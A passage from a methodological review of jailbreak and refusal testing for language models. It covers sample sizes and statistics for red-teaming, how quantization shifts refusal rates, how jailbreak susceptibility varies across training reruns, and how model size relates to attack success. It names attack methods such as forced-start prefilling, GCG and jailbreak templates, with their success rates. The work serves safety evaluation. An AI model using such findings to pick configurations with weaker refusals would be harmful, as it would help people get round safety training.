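n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] ≈ −ln τ / (p₁ − p₀)

| Rates compared | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 |

A fixed budget limits how much a single result can shift belief, a limit Kaur calls an evidential ceiling. Ordinary test sets are large enough to provide useful evidence about harms that appear in 1% of responses. For much rarer harms, finding no harmful responses provides little evidence, however varied the prompts are.

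Adaptive attacks can do better if they succeed more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. Suppose a team of attackers breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. But if the team breaks 90% of both kinds, the ratio is 1, and neither success nor failure is evidence about whether the model is safe. A high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test of safety. Kaur recommends measuring the attack's success rate on a reference model known to be unsafe and estimating its success rate on an acceptable one. The second rate is harder to estimate because someone has to decide what counts as acceptable.

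If an expert tries 100 prompts and adjusts each after seeing the previous answer, the results depend on each other, so the whole campaign counts as one trial in this calculation. A second trial would need another expert, or at least the same expert starting over.

### Checking that the prompts are independent

The calculations for 400 or 299 prompts assume that each prompt is an independent draw. Test sets often break this assumption by putting many requests through the same few attack templates or by including paraphrases. If a template fails on one request, it's likely to fail on others too. The usual correction is the design effect:

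design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent trials. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 prompts count as about 158. If none of the 300 succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If all ten prompts in each group give the same result, there are only 30 independent trials and the limit is 9.5%. Kaur says this adjustment is approximate and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

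The assumption of independence is easy to test when some attacks succeed. Suppose the 400 prompts in the earlier comparison came from 40 templates with ten requests each. At a success rate of 15%, chance alone would make the number of successes per template vary with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the actual figure is 1.6, the variance is about twice what independence predicts, which means a design effect of about 2. The tester should then check the differences between the versions in the same way. If they cluster as strongly, the paired interval widens from 1.1 to 6.9 points to −0.1 to 8.1 points. The wider interval includes zero, so the evidence that A is worse becomes inconclusive.

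This correction can be large. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that it tripled the standard error. If a version never fails, its results contain no variation from which to estimate the correlation within groups, so the tester has to borrow an estimate from a version that did fail or assume a cautious value. Removing near-duplicate prompts beforehand, as Larsen did, also helps.

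### Many categories and few searches

Testers often break their results down by type of harm. If they compare two equally safe versions in ten independent categories at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each category needs p below 0.005. A result with p = 0.01 would be fairly convincing if it came from the only planned comparison, but not if it were the lowest of ten p-values.

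Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. A single test on all the prompts needs no such correction, but it can miss a change limited to one category. Kübler and colleagues therefore also test the largest drop in any category, using simulation to calculate how large that drop could be by chance.

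Another option is to use the first breakdown to find categories worth retesting, then test them with new prompts. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven behaviours, the overall score didn't change, but the scores for two behaviours did. The clearest change appeared again on new questions, although it shrank from about 18 points to 12. Some shrinkage is normal, because a category that stands out in a first test often does so partly by chance.

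A study may collect thousands of answers from only a few attack searches. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* ran three searches against each model. For cybercrime on Gemma 2, their success rates were 11%, 81% and 50%. Collecting more answers to the prompts from one search would measure that search's success rate more precisely, but wouldn't show how well another search might do.

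A permutation test can compare two models using the searches as the trials. With three searches per model, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, and the p-value is the fraction of these that separate the results at least as clearly as the real grouping. Even if every result for one model is higher than every result for the other, swapping the two groups gives an equally extreme division, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/20 = 0.10. The first version of the Gemma study reported p-values of about 0.03 because of a programming error, and the revised version doesn't claim statistical significance. With four searches per model, the lowest possible value is 2/70, or about 0.03, and with five it is 2/252, or about 0.008.

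## Comparing a compressed copy with its original

A compressed copy has the same training as the original. If the two behave differently with the same prompts, software and settings, and chance doesn't explain the difference, the cause must be the rounding of the weights. A researcher can also change the rounding and measure how refusal changes.

### How the rounding works, and who does it

Developers usually publish weights with 16 bits each. Quantization to 8 bits leaves 256 possible values for a weight, and quantization to 4 bits leaves 16. In the simplest scheme, the software takes weights in groups of 64 and spaces the available values evenly across each group's range. If a group runs from −0.30 to 0.30, the 16 values are 0.04 apart, so a weight of 0.13 rounds to 0.14, an error of 0.01. The largest possible error in that group is 0.02, or about 0.001 with 8 bits. The software also stores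 a scale and offset for each group, so a "4-bit" copy takes about 4.5 bits per weight.

Other schemes choose the values differently. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to decide which errors matter most. Q4_K_M, a popular format for the program llama.cpp, searches for the scale that best fits each small block of weights.

Third parties make many of these copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found new intermediaries who compress and repackage other people's models. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek.

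These intermediaries rarely document what they did. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 of the most-downloaded collections of llama.cpp files. Only 19 named the software version, and none fully recorded how the publisher had built the compression software. For one small Qwen model, they could not exactly recreate any of the publisher's 23 compressed files from the format names alone, but they matched all 23 once they copied the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model. Two files labelled Q4_K_M can therefore contain different weights, and a safety result for one may not hold for the other.

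### Audits that disagree

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found no quantization method that was consistently safest. Their audit now covers 66 quantized variants. The first version compared four methods on two models, using 1,067 questions chosen to be hard to answer safely. A 4-bit method called QUIK left Llama 3.1 8B's share of safe answers at 93%, but cut Mistral 7B's from 85% to 76%. AWQ lowered Llama's share by 3.6 points and Mistral's by 1.7, so QUIK was the safer of the two for Llama and AWQ was safer for Mistral.

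Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 compressed copies of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The largest change in the refusal rate, according to a judge model, depended heavily on the format:

| Format | Copies tested | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 4 | 2.6 points |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 6 | 8.2 points |
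| Q2_K (2-bit) | 6 | 16.4 points |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 51.4 points |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 56.8 points |

Nine of the copies lost at least 10 points of refusal on the audit's direct measure, while their quality scores fell by less than two points or rose. A developer who tested safety only when quality had dropped by two points or more would have approved all nine.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports more reassuring results for AWQ, the format with the largest change in Kadadekar's audit. It compares nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. For seven of them, the 4-bit AWQ copy's attack success rate was no higher than the original's. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

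The audits used different models, prompts and judges, any of which could explain the disagreement. In some models, any change to the weights may damage refusal, or the effect may depend on the exact errors a particular compression introduces.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya designed a study in November 2026 to separate these explanations, using Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data, but recorded them in a private repository rather than a public registry. Each copy received the same prompts as its 16-bit original, and every model used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token.

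The comparison used two settings. In the forced start, the software wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued it. This tests whether the model can still refuse after a compliant opening, where shallow alignment should leave it weakest. It isn't a realistic attack, since anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly. In the free start, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and wrote each reply from the beginning. Kaya had explored this setting with 200 other prompts and held these 400 back for the final test.

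A judge model decided whether each reply did at least part of what the prompt asked. The table gives the change in that rate from the original, in percentage points:

| Model | 8-bit, forced start | 4-bit, forced start | 4-bit, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | **+6.2** | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | **−10.3** |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only the two changes in bold were significant after correction for multiple tests. With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 18.0% of requests before compression and 24.2% after. The verdict changed on 101 requests, from harmless to harmful on 68 and from harmful to harmless on 33. A split this uneven is very unlikely to arise by chance (McNemar's test).

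Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of forced-start replies without knowing which copy had produced which reply. Qwen2.5-3B's shift was +19.4 points by these labels, about three times the judge's figure. Much of the gap probably comes from the limit of 128 tokens per reply. In many replies, the model had begun to comply when the text was cut off, and Kaya counted these replies as harmful more often than the judge did.

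The human estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 6 to 33 points, so the direction of the shift is well supported but its size isn't. Kaya labelled only 25 of the 393 Qwen2.5-3B pairs in which the judge had found neither reply harmful. Each of those 25 stands for about 16 requests, so changing the label on one reply can move the estimate by 2.8 points.

Llama-3.2-3B moved the other way. In the free start, the original complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The 8-bit copy's rate was only 1.3 points lower than the original's, which is within the range of chance. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), while its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. It seems to have become more likely to refuse prompts in that style rather than better at recognising harm,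 although the comparison on harmless requests was exploratory.

Qwen3-4B shows why the held-out prompts were necessary. Its 4-bit copy's compliance rate was 10 percentage points higher than the original's on the 200 exploratory prompts, but only 3.8 points higher on the held-out ones.

A general loss of ability doesn't explain the two shifts. Kaya measured ability by the probability that each copy gave to the original's answers to harmless prompts. Llama-3.2-3B lost the least ability of the three models at 4 bits, yet its behaviour shifted the most. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, reduced ability the most in every model but left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start rate almost unchanged.

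### Why a changed verdict proves little

A list of prompts that the original refuses and the copy answers is weak evidence that compression made the model less safe. When Kaya reran 100 requests on each of two originals, every reply was identical. The 8-bit copies replied differently from their originals to most requests, and the judge's verdict changed on up to a tenth of them, although the overall rates barely moved.

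Many forced-start replies are close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so a tiny change in the weights can alter an early token and tip the rest of the reply either way. With a forced start, the original Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit copy received different verdicts on 104 requests, 52 in each direction. Reporting only the 52 that became harmful would make it look as if compression had done serious damage.

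Random sampling alone causes about as much change as compression. When Kaya sampled replies from the original Llama-3.2-3B, two runs disagreed on 18.9% of requests. A run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy disagreed on 19.4%.

Compression has similar effects on other kinds of decision. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one model was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of questions, and those questions accounted for at least 98% of the decisions that changed at 8 bits and at least 86% at 4 bits. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested compressed reward models, which score answers during training. In one, 3.99% of decisions changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.03 points because the corrections and new errors almost cancelled out.

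### Altering the error on purpose

An 8-bit copy has much smaller errors than a 4-bit one, so it can't show whether any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would have had the same effect. Kaya therefore built further copies by manipulating the 4-bit errors. The earlier weight of 0.13, which rounding turned into 0.14, shows how:

1. **Measure the error.** Subtract each original weight from its rounded value. Here the error is +0.01. As a check, Kaya added the errors back to the original weights and got nearly the same two shifts.
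2. **Shuffle it.** Swap the errors around within each group of 64 weights, so that the same errors fall on different weights.
3. **Replace it with random noise.** Draw random errors with the same overall size in each row of weights.
4. **Flip its sign.** The weight becomes 0.12 instead of 0.14.
5. **Scale it.** Half the error gives 0.135, and double gives 0.15.

If any disturbance to its weights shifts a model in the same direction, the shuffled, random and sign-flipped errors should all do so. If the pattern of errors matters, the effects of the shuffled and random errors should roughly average out, and the sign-flipped errors should shift the model in the opposite direction from the compression errors.

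| Error added to the original | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Sign flipped | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The results favour the second explanation. The six shuffled and random copies average +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and neither average differs significantly from zero. The real copies differ clearly from those averages. Flipping the sign reversed the direction of both estimates, though neither flipped result is significant by itself. Larger errors produced larger shifts.

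The evidence is clearer for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's three shuffled copies average −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, so part of its change may not depend on which weight gets which error. One of its random copies also complied 6.5 points more often than the original, a rise that is significant on its own. An arbitrary disturbance of this size can evidently change refusal substantially, and in an unpredictable direction.

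Even the half-size errors made Llama-3.2-3B comply 5.8 points less often. They barely changed the probability it gave to ordinary text, so a routine quality check would probably have missed them.

Compression methods differ in the patterns of error they produce, and their effects also differed. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8) but not Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0). Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, which is consistent with the small changes Kadadekar reported for that format. Another 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B with the same number of bits per weight shifted by 4.1 points, so size doesn't explain the Q4_K_M result.

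This could explain why audits disagree even about the same model. In Kadadekar's audit, refusal fell by more than 20 points in the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B, but Kaya's GPTQ copy complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original. The two studies also used different prompts and measures, so rounding may be only part of the explanation.

Measuring a model's internals can't yet replace testing its behaviour. Kaya found that the 4-bit errors moved activations along the refusal direction as expected, but so did errors that left behaviour unchanged. In Kadadekar's compressed copies, the refusal direction stayed almost the same (cosine similarity above 0.97) even when refusal collapsed. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, propose measuring whether a compressed model still detects danger before it replies, but detection doesn't guarantee refusal.

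### How far the result reaches

Kaya's study covers three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and only two of them went through the full set of altered errors. The effect could differ in a model ten times the size. The study used greedy decoding with one reply per prompt, whereas models in ordinary use sample their replies. Kaya was the only human labeller and labelled only the forced-start replies, so the Llama-3.2-3B result depends on automated judges.

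The study also covers few formats. Kaya made the Q4_K_M copies without an importance matrix, a file of statistics the software uses to identify which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai found that 62 of their 198 popular files were recorded as using one. Because the exact errors matter, the reassuring Q4_K_M result may not apply to those files.

### Testing a copy before release

The evidence supports testing every compressed copy against its own original, whatever its format:

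1. **Fix the exact file.** Record its cryptographic hash (a fingerprint of its contents), the software that will run it and the settings. These include any compression of the key-value cache, the model's working memory of the conversation. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found that compressing this cache cost Mistral-7B 15.2% of its refusals while its ability to predict text barely changed.
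2. **Make an 8-bit copy as a control.** It shows how many verdicts change when the overall rate stays put.
3. **Give the original and both copies the same prompts.** Include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. Add a forced start if users will be able to write the opening of a reply. Allow replies long enough to finish.
4. **Test safety alongside quality.** A good quality score is no reason to skip the safety test.
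5. **Compare rates, with a margin chosen beforehand.** If verdicts change on 18% of prompts, as in Kaya's 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, a test needs about 620 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that two equally safe versions differ by less than five points. A two-point margin needs about 3,900.
6. **Have people check a sample of replies from each version**, including some that the judge considered harmless.
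7. **If the rate has shifted, try another format and repeat the test.** Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit copy in the study shifted significantly after correction. Smaller groups and a mixture of 4-bit and 6-bit weights did not remove Qwen2.5-3B's shift.

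## Repeating the same training

A compressed copy differs from its original only by rounding, but training again on the same data produces a model with entirely different weights. If the same attacks work on the second model, a tester can attribute their success to the data and the safety training. If they don't, the results from testing one checkpoint depend partly on chance differences between training runs.

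Repeating the same training makes little difference to a model's ordinary abilities. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and found language modelling largely stable, with some exceptions. Those models had no safety training, so the comparison doesn't show whether refusal is equally stable. In October 2026, Chang and colleagues published what appears to be the first direct test of whether repeating a pretraining run produces a model vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

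### An experiment with 150 models

The experiment builds on a public collection of models from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well small experiments predict the best pretraining data. The collection covers 25 pretraining datasets. For each one, it includes three complete runs of a 1-billion-parameter model that differ only in the random seed, which sets both the starting weights and the order of the data.

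Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, producing about 9.6 million responses. Of the prompts, 2,000 came from WildJailbreak and 1,212 from HarmBench. Each HarmBench prompt puts one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 human-written attack templates. A judge model called WildGuard labelled the responses, and each model's non-refusal rate on each prompt was calculated from those labels.

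To compare two models, the researchers correlated these rates across the prompts. A correlation near 1 means that prompts that often break one model also tend to break the other, and 0 means no such relationship. A difference in overall level doesn't affect the correlation, so it would still be 1 if one model's rate were ten points higher than the other's on every prompt.

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would fall short of 1. To correct for this, the researchers split each model's responses into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed. After an adjustment for the smaller number of responses in each half, this gives the model's reliability, ρ. The corrected correlation between models A and B is:

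corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(ρ_A × ρ_B)

In one group of twelve models, the reliabilities were around 0.945. Pairs from the same pretraining run had an average measured correlation of 0.930, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.930 / 0.945 = 0.984. To check the method, the researchers repeated the safety training of all twelve models with the examples in the same order, changing only how the processors divided the work. The corrected correlation between each model and its repeat averaged 0.9999, so values clearly below 1 reflect real differences between models.

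### Which prompts break a model

| What differs between the two models | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of the safety-training examples | 0.984 |
| The same, plus the pretraining run | 0.811 |
| The same, plus the pretraining data | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data lowered it by only another 0.032. The averages were in this order for all 25 datasets. Even the least similar pair from one pretraining run (0.966) was more alike than the most similar pair from two runs on the same data (0.857).

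Much of the 0.811 correlation comes from some templates being strong and some requests being easy to refuse, whatever the model. For the HarmBench prompts, Chang and colleagues estimated both effects and subtracted them, leaving a measure of how well a particular template works with a particular request. The correlation for this remainder was 0.946 within one pretraining run, but only 0.421 between two runs on the same data.

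The change is also visible in individual prompts. Of the prompts that got past one model at least nine times in ten, 75.0% did the same on a model with reordered safety training, 60.9% on a model with a new pretraining run, and 58.7% on a model with new data as well. Many of the others fell only slightly below nine in ten. Only about 0.2% of prompts got past one model at least nine times in ten and another model trained on the same data at most one time in ten.

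Strong prompts therefore carry over fairly well as a group. The 10% of prompts that most often broke one model broke a separately pretrained model 93% as often. The success of some prompts hardly depended on the training run, since 151 of the 3,212 prompts broke all twelve models from one dataset at least 90% of the time.

The remaining differences are distinctive enough to identify a model's pretraining run. The researchers compared non-refusal rates and matched each model to the other model from the same run in all 75 cases. They still succeeded 98% of the time with 50 randomly chosen prompts. The same method identified the pretraining data in only 24 of 50 cases.

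All these comparisons kept the safety data fixed. The researchers also repeated part of the experiment with the same number of safety examples from other public collections. A new pretraining run made about as much difference as before. But two models from the same pretraining run, one trained on the original safety data and one on the replacement, had a correlation of only 0.558, and this fell to 0.470 when the pretraining runs also differed. Changing the safety data therefore affected which prompts broke a model much more than repeating pretraining did. The conclusion that jailbreaks depend mainly on the pretraining run applies only when the safety data stays the same.

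### Which attack works best

Researchers often rank attacks by testing them on one checkpoint. Chang and colleagues checked how well such a ranking holds on other models by averaging the non-refusal rates for each of the 91 templates. The same template ranked first on both models in 67% of pairs when only the order of the safety training differed, but in only 27% of pairs when the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

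First place can change hands when two templates are nearly tied, so it is more informative to ask how often a clear lead reverses:

| Template's lead on one model | Reversed after reordered safety training | Reversed after a new pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 points | 2.2% | 25.3% |
| More than 20 points | 0.05% | 8.9% |

If one attack beats another by 15 points on a single checkpoint, there is about a one-in-four chance that the order would reverse on a second pretraining run. This risk may be smaller in studies with hundreds of requests per attack. Each template here had only 5 to 24 prompts, so the peculiarities of single prompts averaged out less.

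### The same seed, run again

The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so one might expect reusing it to reproduce the model. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one model twice more from its original seed, on their own hardware. The starting weights were bit-for-bit identical.

In short trial runs that repeated the same training, the weights differed by about 2.5 parts in a million after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. A likely cause is that processors working in parallel add numbers in a varying order. This changes the rounding slightly, and every later step builds on the result. By the end of training, the weights of the two reruns were about 94% as far from the original run's weights as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

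The weaknesses of the original and its two reruns had also diverged. Their correlation averaged 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from the same run. Two further runs each shared only the starting weights or only the data order with the original, and neither shared factor detectably increased the correlation.

This part of the experiment used only one dataset and a few runs, so the small advantage of reusing a seed is uncertain. It is clearer that a developer who publishes the data, code and seed, but not the weights, hasn't given outsiders enough to recreate the model's particular weaknesses.

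### How often a model breaks

In a separate analysis, Chang and colleagues divided the variance in overall non-refusal rate across the 150 models into three parts. The pretraining data explained 49%, the pretraining run 32% and the order of the safety training 19%. The pretraining data therefore matters much more for how often a model fails to refuse than for which prompts it fails to refuse.

These shares are imprecise. The 95% interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%. With a different judge model, Qwen3Guard, the shares were 23%, 49% and 28%, with the pretraining run having the largest. All three clearly contribute, but their order of importance isn't settled.

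The same analysis shows how many models a study needs. On WildGuard's labels, the standard deviation due to the pretraining run was 2.7 percentage points, and the one due to the safety-training order was 2.1. If a study uses B pretraining runs per dataset and repeats the safety training S times on each, the standard error of the dataset's average rate is approximately:

√(2.7²/B + 2.1²/(B × S))

| Pretraining runs | Safety trainings per run | Standard error |
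|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 points |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 points |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 points |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 points |

Repeating only the safety training took about 30 processor-hours in this experiment, compared with about 745 for a pretraining run. But it reduces only the second term, so even an unlimited number of repeats on one pretraining run would leave an error of 2.7 points.

The standard deviation between datasets was only 3.5 points, about the same as the error from using one model. As a result, comparing two datasets using one model from each put them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models from each dataset. For datasets whose averages were at least two points apart, the error rate was still 14.8%.

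Ability scores varied much less than jailbreak results. Across repeated pretraining runs on the same data, the average score on ten ability benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. A developer who repeated a run and saw almost the same benchmark results could wrongly assume that the jailbreak results would match as closely.

### Limits of the experiment

WildGuard often misclassified refusals of jailbreak prompts as compliance, which made the models look much more vulnerable than they were. Its average non-refusal rate was 0.528. Correcting this with 400 responses that two of the researchers labelled by hand lowered the estimate to 0.278, with an interval from 0.230 to 0.324.

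Correlations are less sensitive to this error, because multiplying all of a model's rates by the same factor leaves its correlations unchanged. But two models from one pretraining run often write nearly identical responses, and the judge may make the same mistake on both, which would exaggerate how similar the models are. To check, the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's verdicts. The uncorrected correlation was higher within a pretraining run than between runs, by 0.156 with the researchers' labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The interval for the 0.156 difference runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real, but the judge may account for part of its size.

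The models are also small, and all came from one family of pretraining runs and one safety-training method. Each of the twelve models examined closely refused only 70% to 78% of plain harmful requests, and a model that refuses nearly all of them might behave differently. The effect also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but whether it grew or shrank with size depended on how the judge scored the responses, so there is no reliable trend to extend to larger models. Testing larger models directly would take a lot of compute, since a single pretraining run at 7 billion parameters takes about 15,000 processor-hours.

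### Differences that arise later in training

Repeating only the last stage of training can also change a safety result. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless datasets, using five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. After each pass through the data, they tested the models on SORRY-Bench's plain harmful requests.

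Two models trained with the same recipe fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. This nine-point gap is the largest of many comparisons, and sampling the responses at a temperature of 0.7 contributed to it. It is still roughly compatible with the experiment on 150 models, where the standard deviation of 2.1 points between safety-training seeds would typically spread five models over about five points.

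Every fine-tuned group fulfilled more harmful requests than its starting model, so one seed would have been enough to detect that fine-tuning weakened refusal, but not to detect smaller effects. For example, the fine-tuned Llama models were slightly more harmful on average at a higher temperature, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped, so a single pair of tests could have shown the opposite. Fraser and colleagues argue that five runs of one model can be more useful than single runs of five models.

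A difference can also stay hidden until the next stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split the training of a partly pretrained model with 1 billion parameters into six branches. The branches differed only in their last 500 million tokens, about 1% of the total. One branch got ordinary web text, for example, and another got text about harmful scenarios with safety critiques. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included safety examples.

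After this stage, the branches' refusal rates on plain harmful requests differed by only about one point. The researchers then gave both branches the same preference training, aimed at helpfulness rather than safety. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the web-text branch and 24.0 points in the safety-text branch. A similar difference appeared when they used reinforcement learning to teach both branches arithmetic. Training on safety text and then web text gave much less protection than the reverse order.

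The effect may be negligible in a fully pretrained model. When the researchers added the same 500 million tokens after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion, the advantage shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5. The safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But the experiment does show that two models with equal refusal rates halfway through training can differ at the end, so developers need to test the final checkpoint.

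### When an old result still applies

A developer who repeats the same safety training on the same pretrained model can expect old jailbreak results to predict the new ones well. The overall success rate may change by a few points and a different attack may become the most successful, but mostly the same prompts will work. If the safety data is new, the developer can't assume this, even with the same pretrained model.

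After a new pretraining run, replaying the old attacks is still worthwhile because prompts that worked well on the old model tend to work fairly well on the new one. But the replay can miss weaknesses that only the new model has, and the attack that worked best before probably won't be the best now. The developer should also search for new attacks, even if the data and safety training haven't changed.

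Whether one checkpoint is enough depends on what a study claims. It is enough for a claim about that particular checkpoint, which might be a released model that thousands of people download. It is weak evidence that a dataset makes models safer, or that one attack is generally stronger than another.

Suppose a study pretrains one small model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and the filtered model breaks four points less often. If each model's standard error is 3.44 points, as in the experiment on 150 models, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 3.44 = 4.9 points. The 95% interval extends about 9.5 points on either side of the estimate, so the study hasn't shown that filtering helped. With three pretraining runs per dataset, the interval would extend about 5.5 points, still too wide to establish a four-point difference. Testing more prompts on the same two models wouldn't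 solve the problem, because the uncertainty comes from the training runs.

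## Comparing sizes, reasoning models, distilled models and fine-tuned models

Two runs of the same recipe differ only by chance, but a smaller version, a reasoning version or a fine-tuned copy is made deliberately and usually differs in several ways at once. For example, a developer may train a small model by a different method from a large one, and its users may compress it to fit on a laptop.

### Size

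In 2024, HarmBench tested families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It found no link between size and robustness within a family and argued that training data and methods mattered more. Later studies have found almost every possible relationship between size and robustness.

Li and colleagues tested 32 open models from 13 families, ranging from 3 to 235 billion parameters. They used about 22,000 harmful prompts covering 56 jailbreak techniques and found no general correlation between model size and attack success. The larger Gemma 3 model was safer than the smaller one, but in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families, larger models tended to be more vulnerable. The study included only two sizes each of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, which is too few to establish a trend.

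Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, ran HarmBench's requests on four GPT releases and five sizes of DeepSeek's distilled models. The table gives the DeepSeek success rates (%) for plain requests and three of the attacks:

| Attack | 1.5B | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 40.0 |
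| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 33.4 | 43.1 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 55.3 |
| Tree search | 36.9 | 50.9 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 52.8 |
| Persuasion | 15.9 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 17.2 | 19.4 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise the rise from 33% to 55% under Greedy Coordinate Gradient. But the 14B model was barely more vulnerable to that attack than the 1.5B one, and the rates for persuasion and plain requests hardly changed above 7B. The models also had different base models. Li and colleagues list a maths-specialised Qwen model for the 7B version and general-purpose Qwen models for the 14B and 32B versions.

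The choice of attack can reverse a comparison between model families. Plain requests succeeded on 9.7% of attempts against GPT-4 Turbo and 40.0% against the 32B DeepSeek model. Tree search succeeded slightly more often against GPT-4 Turbo (57.7%) than against the DeepSeek model (52.8%).

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, found a steep improvement with size. Pal gave twelve models 400 harmful requests, first as they stood and then inside published jailbreak templates. These are the results (%) for the two families with several sizes:

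| Model | Success, plain | Success, jailbreak | Neither clear refusal nor clear compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8 | 70.8 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 51.2 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8 | 12.6 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0 | 65.6 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6 | 53.8 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4 | 17.4 | 2.1 |

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of models. For Llama, Li and colleagues compared 8B with 70B, while Pal compared 1B and 3B with 70B. Both results could be right if most of the improvement happens below 8B. The attacks also differed, because Li and colleagues' overall score takes the worst result on each dataset from several attacks, including forced starts, which Pal didn't use.

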